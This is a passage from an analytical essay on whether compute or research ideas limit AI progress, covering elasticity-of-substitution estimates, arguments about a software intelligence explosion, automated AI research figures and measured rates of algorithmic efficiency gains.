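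Sutskever himself raises another difficulty, that neurons may do more computation than we think. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain comes to about 6 × 10²² operations over twenty years, about a sixtieth of what V3's training took. If the true figure were a thousand times higher, those twenty years would take about 17 times as much computation as training V3. A method that copied the brain would then need less data but more compute, so it would help a laboratory that had run out of text but not one that was short of chips.

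Sutskever gives one example of what might make a better method. When developers train a reasoning model with the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A learner driver, by contrast, can sense how well they are doing all the time. A value function gives a model a similar running estimate, and a good one would let it learn that an approach was failing long before it reached the end. But Sutskever thinks that anything a value function can do is also possible without one, only more slowly, so it would be an idea that saves compute, like DeepSeek's. He regards the ability to generalise from little data as more fundamental.

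### Why most ideas can still be worth little

The view that ideas set the pace is compatible with Bob's view that most proposals fail. Even the successes vary a great deal. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. About 13 of the smallest improvements, multiplied together, equal one of the largest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes changes to the core learning algorithm as similarly uneven, with the transformer making a huge difference and everything since 2018 adding perhaps another factor of 10. If that is roughly right, losing a typical idea would hardly slow progress.

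An idea is also worth less when many people are working on close variants of it. Part of Sutskever's complaint about the age of scaling is that companies with plenty of researchers all followed the same recipe. When Patel asked Sutskever what a million copies of him would achieve, he said he expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently.

He also doesn't expect an important idea to stay with its discoverer. If one company built a system that learned as people do, he thinks its rivals would not know how it worked, but would know that something different was possible and start trying to work it out. He notes that after past advances by one company, others produced something similar after a while.

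## The case that compute and ideas need each other

In Sutskever's history of the field, the scarce input alternates between ideas and compute. A third view is that each is of little use without the other. Researchers need compute to find out whether a method works, and chips achieve little without good methods to run on them. If so, which one limits progress depends on how much of each the field already has, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed will bring diminishing returns.

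How soon it stops helping depends on the elasticity of substitution.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists often describe two inputs that work together with this formula:

R = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it, and E is experimental compute. R is effective research effort, which determines how fast better methods arrive. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much labour matters, and ρ reflects how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

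Labour replaces compute when a researcher designs a better experiment, stops a hopeless run early, or learns enough from a small model to skip the large one.

Suppose a is 0.5 and L and E both start at 1, so R is also 1. A laboratory then gets ten times the labour but no extra compute.

| σ | ρ | Research effort with ten times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | none |
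| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | none |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| near 0 | very negative | 1.0 | 1 |

When σ is 0.5, the formula gives 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. With unlimited labour, the first term would fall to zero and the result would be 1/0.5, or 2. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula would divide by zero, but as ρ approaches 0 it approaches L^a × E^(1−a), the Cobb–Douglas function. With a at 0.5, this gives the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

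At the starting point, 1 per cent more of either input raises research effort by 0.5 per cent, whatever σ is. If labour then grows tenfold, compute stays the same and σ is 0.5, another 1 per cent of labour adds only 0.09 per cent, while 1 per cent more compute adds 0.91 per cent, so compute is now the binding constraint. People who disagree about σ can therefore agree on what a laboratory should buy next month, but they will disagree about what happens when one input grows enormously, as research labour would if AI systems could do the research.

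The formula treats the inputs alike, so ten times the compute with the same staff would run into the same kind of ceiling.

### Estimating σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI companies. They assumed that a company which wants a certain amount of research buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute that will produce it. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, such a company uses more compute per employee, and the change is larger if compute can easily replace people. With the formula above, this becomes

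ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If a 1 per cent rise in w/r goes with a 2 per cent rise in compute per employee, σ is 2.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. The main regressions use 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook and the price of compute from GPU rental rates. They calculated some wages from financial statements and estimated the rest from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. They compared each company with itself over time.

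Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. But research may depend more on the number of experiments close in size to the best current models than on the number of FLOP, and each of those experiments takes more compute as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted frontier-scale experiments instead of FLOP, their estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

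A hypothetical example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose that over several years wages stay level, the price of a FLOP falls by 90%, the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, and companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute. A frontier-scale experiment then costs ten times as much.

Companies are spending a larger share on compute. If researchers need FLOP, which have become cheaper, companies would do this only if they were using compute in place of people, so the two must be substitutes. If researchers need frontier-scale experiments, which have become more expensive, companies are presumably spending a larger share on them because they can't manage without them, so compute and people are complements.

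Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. Allowing for the size of frontier models changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if plain FLOP were the correct measure. That counts in favour of the second version, but the second version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute is always a third of training compute, which implies that every company could run the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year. The data therefore can't show what happens when that number changes. In effect, the estimate depends on whether companies hired fewer people when labour was relatively expensive, given the size of their training runs.

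The first estimate also falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020. It falls to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated differently, which would make the inputs weak complements. The estimates for frontier-scale experiments stay near or below zero in all these checks, but these estimates all depend on the assumption about research compute. Companies may not respond to rental prices at all, since some get much of their compute through deals with investors.

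### Earlier estimates of the weight on compute

Two other papers are sometimes cited on this question, but they mostly measure a, the relative weight of labour and compute, and not σ.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, collected the compute costs and performance of 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They estimated the human skill behind each model from its authors' publication records. They estimate that research using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as science and engineering research in the United States, and report that their results hold under different assumptions about σ.

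*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses a Cobb–Douglas function to explain why computing resources have doubled roughly every two years while the numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled only about every ten. The function gives compute a weight of 0.20. With a constant workforce, doubling compute therefore multiplies output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so compute must double five times for output to double.

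The 0.20 comes from the share of income that American research organisations spend on things other than payroll, not from data on AI, so it may be too low for a laboratory that trains large models. Scores on AI tests have also improved faster than papers and patents, doubling every two and a half to three years on Douglas and Verstyuk's index. They suspect that AI's share of all computing has grown, but their compute figures don't include that growth.

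The weight on compute matters a great deal even if everyone agrees about σ. With σ at 1, ten times the labour would raise research effort 6.3-fold if the weight on compute were 0.20, but only 1.6-fold if it were 0.80. Douglas and Verstyuk find that a Cobb–Douglas function fits well over several decades, but this function assumes that σ is 1, so the good fit is no evidence that it is.

### Why cheaper training raises spending on compute

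If compute and ideas were simply substitutes, we might expect a company with better methods to buy fewer chips. A laboratory that only wanted to reproduce last year's model could do that. If better methods cut the compute it needed by two-thirds, its compute bill would fall by the same proportion, assuming chip prices didn't change.

Laboratories usually want a better model than last year's, though. Better methods let each dollar buy more capability, which makes more training runs worth the money. If effective compute becomes three times cheaper and a company responds by buying five times as much, its bill rises by two-thirds. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year while methods were improving. Competition and investors' hopes also pushed spending up, so the trend doesn't show how much of the increase came from better methods.

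Besiroglu and colleagues use a growth model with the same mechanism. When capital becomes more productive in research, people invest more in it, so each scientist has more equipment. Cunningham and colleagues add a financial link, where better models bring in revenue or investment that pays for more chips. If researchers need frontier-scale experiments, a laboratory has to keep increasing its experimental compute to run the same number of tests as its models grow.

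Methods and training compute can also each affect how much the other improves the finished model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Raising only A to 100 leaves C at 100, because the laboratory lacks the compute to use the better methods. Raising T to 100 as well brings C to 10,000. Scale-dependent innovations such as the transformer behave a little like this, since their advantage grows with compute.

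This may partly reflect what researchers have chosen to look for. People who expect to have ten times the compute in a year or two have good reason to develop methods that suit large models. If their supply of chips were fixed, they might look for ways to get more out of small models, as some academic groups already do.

### Davidson's argument that compute may not bind until late

The value of σ matters most in the debate about whether AI could speed up its own development. Better methods would let a laboratory run more and better automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find still better methods. If this keeps accelerating progress without more hardware, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

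Tom Davidson discusses the main objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to a study of American manufacturing that put σ between labour and capital at about 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. If AI research worked the same way and a were 0.5, even an unlimited number of automated researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the maximum speed-up between about 2 and 100 times.

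Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide. In most of these studies, the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. Companies also reorganise their work around whatever input becomes plentiful, and long-run estimates of ρ are closer to 0. People take years to reorganise in this way, but fast AI systems might take only weeks.

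The studies also compare different numbers of workers, not workers of different quality. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. These are only eight guesses, but they suggest that improving the quality of research labour may speed up progress more than adding staff.

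He also questions whether the number of experiments is fixed. If better methods halve the compute that a model needs, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality with the same chips. In the simplest case, better methods reduce the compute needed for each experiment and each automated researcher in the same proportion. Both inputs then grow at the same rate, so σ doesn't matter. The argument fails if useful experiments have to stay close to the size of the largest training runs and the laboratory keeps using all its chips for those runs.

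Davidson's own estimate of ρ, probably between −0.2 and 0, is based mainly on how fast he thinks progress could possibly go. He imagines an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers who optimise every piece of software, design much better experiments and stop failing runs early. He finds it implausible that the most they could speed up progress is less than tenfold, and doubts that the limit is even as low as thirtyfold. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

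The table below applies the formula with a at 0.5 and compute fixed.

| ρ | Ten times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

With ten times the labour, the choice of ρ hardly matters. Davidson concludes that within his range of ρ, compute would probably not stop an acceleration in its early stages, though it could after a few orders of magnitude of progress. His view of what counts as early may be slightly too broad, since with 1,000 times the labour the two ends of his range already give rates of progress that differ by a factor of three. But even the lower rate would mean ten years of progress in one.

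He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

### Objections from readers

One reader who replied to Davidson's essay thought that the formula with a low σ fits the history of the field badly. Compute for AI experiments has grown perhaps a hundred-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012, while research labour has grown roughly a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If the two were strong complements, either extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing in 2012 or extra chips would achieve almost nothing today, and neither seems true.

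Davidson agreed that this was good evidence against a low σ for plain compute. He thought it was much weaker evidence against a low σ for frontier-scale experiments, because laboratories have made their largest training runs bigger as they bought more chips. The number of such experiments they can run may have changed little, so frontier-scale experiments could be a strong complement to labour and still be consistent with the historical record.

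His essay also argued against that version on the grounds that the number of frontier-scale experiments the world can afford has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress in methods hasn't slowed. Another reader replied that the number need not fall within a single company. A laboratory that goes from spending $1 million on a model to spending $100 million can still use half its training compute for 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale. Davidson still thought the largest runs had grown faster than laboratories' total compute, but he wasn't confident.

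A thought experiment supports his view. A company has all of OpenAI's chips, but its staff think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. If this company would make progress about ten times more slowly, labour matters a great deal below the present human level, and it would be a strange coincidence if it stopped mattering just above it. Someone who believes in a tight compute bottleneck has to say that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, while OpenAI happens to be near the point where chips run short. That isn't absurd, because researchers at real laboratories do ask for more compute.

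Other limits have little to do with the number of chips. Some experiments can't start until earlier ones finish, so adding researchers can shorten the sequence only up to a point. Researchers also seem to learn which experiments are worth running by seeing the results of many earlier ones, and a newly trained AI system may lack that experience.

### What automated research has shown so far

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research to provide some evidence. Cunningham and colleagues get their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from the product of three numbers:

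- **The return to research** is how much methods improve for a given increase in research effort. The efficiency of methods and the inputs to research have both grown about threefold a year, so they set this at 1.
- **The effect of capability on research** is the increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.
- **The effect of methods on capability** is about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute.

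The product must exceed 1, so the second number must exceed 1/6.5, the 15 per cent given earlier. Each extra point takes roughly a sixth more effective compute. If that point also makes research about a sixth more productive, the next point comes as quickly as the last. If it raises productivity by more than that, improvements come faster and faster.

They based their estimate of a 9 per cent productivity gain per point on a comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that engineers got no clear benefit from AI when the first model was released. For the later model, they use a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them four times as productive. A gain of 9 per cent for each of the 16 points compounds to about a fourfold increase.

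The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In another survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. But an average over 16 points can hide faster recent growth. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the gain would have been 19 per cent a point, well above the threshold.

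Anthropic has published more figures, though they are hard to turn into a rate of progress. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared Claude's research decisions with people's, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Anthropic also sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Even so, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling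 of its pace of progress.

One explanation is that compute is the limit. Suppose Claude does make research labour four times as productive. With a at 0.5 and compute fixed, research effort would only double if σ were 1, and would rise 1.6-fold if σ were 0.5. Engineers would write far more code but have to wait for chips to test it.

The other explanation is that the true gain is still small. More code is not the same as more research, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. If labour were only 1.5 times as productive, research effort would rise by about a quarter even with σ at 2. The lack of a doubling fits both explanations, so we can infer little about σ from it.

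An experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives some support to the second. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some cheap improvements quickly, but made almost no further progress once spending on a run reached a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human researchers declined much more slowly. The agents' budget paid for experiments as well as for running the agents, so they seem to have run out of good ideas before they ran out of compute. But these results come from a single run on a small model, and experiments on frontier models cost far more.

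A laboratory could test the two explanations directly by randomly assigning more researchers to some teams and more compute to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of people. They also suggest an even cheaper method, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

### The compute that automated researchers run on

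So far E has stood for the compute that experiments use, but automated researchers also need compute to run. Tadepalli considers only this inference compute, and two ways AI progress can speed up research. It can raise what he calls capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

He finds that AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for a software intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the laboratory has to spread the same chips more thinly across them.

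This differs from the simpler models, in which enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a strong one. Under those models, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, who gives this example, finds it implausible.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. He combines this with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The estimate assumes that a task's length is a good guide to whether AI can do it.

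He calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency, both of which have to exceed 1 for an explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations, which is the more robust result.

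Even if AI systems soon learn to do most research tasks, a laboratory may not have the chips to run enough of them. Tadepalli leaves out both training and experimental compute, and a shortage of either could hold back progress even when both of his conditions are met.

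## How fast the same capability has become cheaper to train

The extent to which better methods ease a shortage of chips depends on the rate of software progress, which researchers express as a yearly factor. A factor of 3 means that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Central estimates for language models run from below 2 to about 20, and the error margins span an even wider range.

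### Finding the least compute that reaches a fixed score

The simpler method is to pick a level of performance and find the smallest training run that reached it in each period. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI used this method to get the 44-fold fall for AlexNet mentioned earlier, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Language models are harder to track because tests go out of date. Old models fail a new test completely, and new models get nearly everything right on an old one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one capability score for each model. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with a different scale.) GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then looked for falling compute in four steps:

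1. Choose a narrow band of scores, such as 0.8 to 1.1.
2. Find the first model in that band with a known training compute.
3. Among the later models in the band, keep each one that used less compute than all the models before it.
4. If at least three models remain, fit a line to their compute over time. The slope gives the yearly rate.

Rates across ten bands ranged from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. The rate was 300 for the band from 1.3 to 1.6 but 10 for the band from 1.4 to 1.7, even though the two bands overlap by two-thirds and the shift between them equals only about two months of progress at the frontier.

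This method gives even stranger results for models released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell that much every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Ho and colleagues use this method only to check their main one.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also used trends of this kind in 2025. His median estimate was a factor of 16 a year and his overall guess was a factor of 20, according to Epoch AI's newsletter.

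### Fitting a model of capability, compute and date

The other method is to assume a formula that relates a model's capability to its training compute and release date, and fit it to as many models as possible. *Algorithmic progress in language models* did this with 231 models, measuring performance by their errors in predicting text. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year.

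Newer models have usually had more compute as well as better software, so a formula can easily give one of them credit for the other's work. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two by using families of models. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes, with the same methods and data, so the differences within a generation should show what compute does by itself. Their formula is

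C = k ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the software. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Within each of three Llama generations, plot C against ln F and measure the slope. The average slope, k, is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score.
2. Use this k to work out b for the other models, as C − k ln F.
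3. Measure how fast b has risen among models at the frontier. It rose by 0.297 a year.
4. Convert this into compute. To gain 0.297 with unchanged software, ln F has to rise by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, so compute has to grow by a factor of e^1.77, which is about 6.

The answer depends heavily on k because the last step divides by it. The Llama 2 models give a rate of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models, for which extra compute seemed to help less, give 20. The rate is higher when compute helps less because matching a given improvement in software then takes more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

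Estimating k from all models together gave 2.7 or 3.5, depending on how the frontier was defined. These figures are probably too low, because the larger models also tended to have better software, and its effect is attributed to compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by METR's time horizon. Within two model families, a tenfold increase in training compute lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. With unchanged software, training compute would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to produce that. If it grew about fourfold a year, better software has to account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. The paper's more careful calculation gives the same result.

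The main estimates are as follows.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, vision, 2012–2019 | Least compute | 1.7 | Not available |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval, updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Statistical model | 6 | 1 to 50 (range across Llama families) |
| Ho and colleagues, check | Least compute | 10 | 2 to 400 (range across bands) |
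| Ho and colleagues, check | Regression | 20 | 7 to 40 (95% interval) |
| Scher | Least compute and judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95% interval) |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

Anson Ho, who led two of these studies, published his best guess for all training compute, including post-training, in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He thinks the evidence is poor but supports a rate of "several times per year", partly because different approaches are all consistent with fast progress. Two other figures in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* fit this rate. Amodei guessed a factor of about 4 a year in 2025, and a study of open models that adjusted for cheaper hardware estimated about 3.

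However, the agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Several rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and both Ho and Whitfill used the Llama 3.1 family to measure how much compute helps.

### Comparisons with GPT-3 and GPT-2

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI used other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement. It found that compute would have had to grow by a factor of 2 to 5 each year, or 32 to about 3,000 over the five years.

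The comparison favours the newer model in two ways. MMLU came out a few months after GPT-3, so only later developers could prepare their models for it. And gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so it uses extra inference compute that the comparison leaves out.

Cunningham and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. They don't break the figure down, and METR (2026) gives the same factor with the qualifier "by some measures".

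The cost of training has fallen by a similar amount. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train and that he can now beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. Part of this saving comes from cheaper chips. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that a dollar bought about 11 times as much computation in 2024 as in 2019. Adjusting for that reduces Karpathy's roughly 600-fold saving to about 55-fold, or a factor of 1.8 a year.

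Gundlach also has a more direct estimate from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31, according to METR (2026). Nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations. The contest started from a reproduction of GPT-2, a 2019 model, so Gundlach spreads the gain over the period since then and gets a factor of 1.6 a year for a fixed model size and dataset.

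Better data, and better use of it, would raise his total from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. This part is much less certain, because OpenAI didn't report how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. Other researchers' figures range from 12 to 100.

A factor of 10 a year would have cut the compute needed for GPT-2's performance by a factor of ten million over seven years. None of these comparisons shows a reduction close to that. Ho's guess could still be right for today's frontier models, since progress may have sped up and some methods save more at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for pre-training alone by Gundlach and his co-authors, which are a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 at the frontier. It would be a mistake to apply one rate to every model and period.

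### Why the numbers are fragile

The most basic problem is a lack of data. The main estimate of 6 depends on a value of k taken from three model families with four models each, and Whitfill and colleagues had only two families. Researchers know least about the models they most want to compare because laboratories have disclosed so little since 2024.

The 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the most money for chips also have the best methods, the formula will attribute some of the gains from those methods to compute and underestimate software progress. If laboratories that are short of chips have unusually good methods, as DeepSeek may have had, it will overestimate software progress.

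Epoch AI's newsletter says that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the study's estimate. If the halving time is off by the same factor, the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Measuring k by comparing models within a family avoids this problem but leaves very few models to work with.

Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing nine tests that major laboratories had reported results on with ten that they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 higher on the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it is about the gain from doubling training compute (with k at 0.168). A one-off doubling would greatly affect an estimate based on a single year, but would have little effect on one based on five. The comparison would also miss training that raises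 test scores in general but improves little else.

Post-training causes errors in both directions. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, so it left out any improvement from post-training. Studies based on recent test scores include some of these improvements, but laboratories seldom say how much compute post-training took. If researchers leave that compute out, the software looks more efficient than it is.

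Distillation is another source of error, because it helps developers match existing models but not surpass them. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of BERT, the model it learned from, and took only 3 per cent as much compute to train. On a graph of compute against performance, this looks like a thirtyfold improvement in software.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. Including them changed the main estimate only from 6 to 5, but laboratories don't always disclose distillation, so the original data may have included some distilled models anyway.

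For a frontier laboratory, it is more useful to know how much better a model it could train with the same compute. The main estimate is that improved software adds about 0.3 a year to the capability score, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Scores at the frontier have risen by 0.55 a year in total, so software would account for about half of the improvement, though its share could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all.

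### What the rate says about the binding constraint

If the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold a year, chips alone can't explain AI progress. Someone with the same number of chips could have trained much better models in 2025 than in 2020.

It is harder to say whether software or compute contributed more. The 2024 study attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to larger models and datasets, using Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over the possible orders of adding the inputs. In the earlier example, where compute grew fivefold a year and software improved threefold, software's share of the growth was about 41 per cent. If software improved tenfold a year instead, its share would be 59 per cent. Across Ho's 80 per cent interval, the share ranges from 30 to 71 per cent, so the same estimates can support either answer.

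But even with an exact rate, we could infer little about which input limits progress now, because research staff and experimental compute have both grown about threefold a year. In the Cobb–Douglas function, research effort then also triples each year, however the weight is divided between labour and compute.

We can infer little from this rate about whether compute or ideas are the binding constraint, because models with different inputs can both produce a rate of about 3. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input to better methods, while the simplest model in Cunningham and colleagues' paper includes only research labour. To choose between the models, we would need cases in which one input grew much faster than the other, or was much easier to get.

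The NanoGPT contest is a rough example of the second kind. A training run takes less than two minutes, so contestants can test an idea for very little money. They cut training time by a factor of about 6.5 a year. This is faster than most estimates for large models, as we might expect if expensive experiments slow research at the frontier. But contestants could borrow methods from research on larger models, and the contest's founder has said some of their tricks probably won't work at larger scales.

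Finding ways to train NanoGPT faster still took time. METR estimates from interviews with two of the most active contestants that each 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of work. A 31-fold speed-up equals about 345 such improvements, which would take one person 5,500 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The estimate is very uncertain, and the early improvements may have been easier, but it suggests that a fairly small amount of skilled labour can achieve a lot when experiments are cheap.

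Experiments can become the main expense even in work on NanoGPT. METR gave its AI agents continuous access to four machines with H100 chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted much less.

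## Whether the gains came from many ideas, a few large ones or better data

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software had improved tenfold a year over that time, V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models have similar designs. Both are transformers, and mixture of experts and better attention seem unlikely to account for a factor of a million.

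Some of the yearly estimates may be too high. A few innovations may also have become much more valuable as training runs grew, and much of the improvement may have come from better data.

### Removing improvements one at a time

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain through experiments. They began with ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well.

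| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark the position of each token | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

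Combined, these gains were smaller than the product of the separate gains. When the team reverted four components at once, to approximate a 2017 transformer, the model became 1.33 times less efficient, whereas the separate results multiply to 3.55. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the team measured a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from the separate results.

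Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. An old component likewise does especially badly in a modern network, which makes its replacement look better than it was. The size of the discrepancy depends on the method, though. These figures, including the 1.33 for the four components, come from curves fitted to many models. Individual training runs gave 2.7 for the same components, which is much closer to the prediction.

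If improvements often overlap like this, multiplying the published gains together will overstate their combined effect. Thirteen 1.2-fold improvements, for example, would produce a roughly tenfold gain only if none of them overlapped.

The team then added estimates from other research of a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, up to 3 for better datasets and about 1.6 for better tokenisers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than the figure the team was trying to explain.

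### Two gains that grow with compute

To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They fitted a curve of this form to each design:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

L is the loss, C is training compute, and A is a constant. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A design with a larger α improves faster as compute grows. The team found an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017 version and 0.067 for the LSTM.

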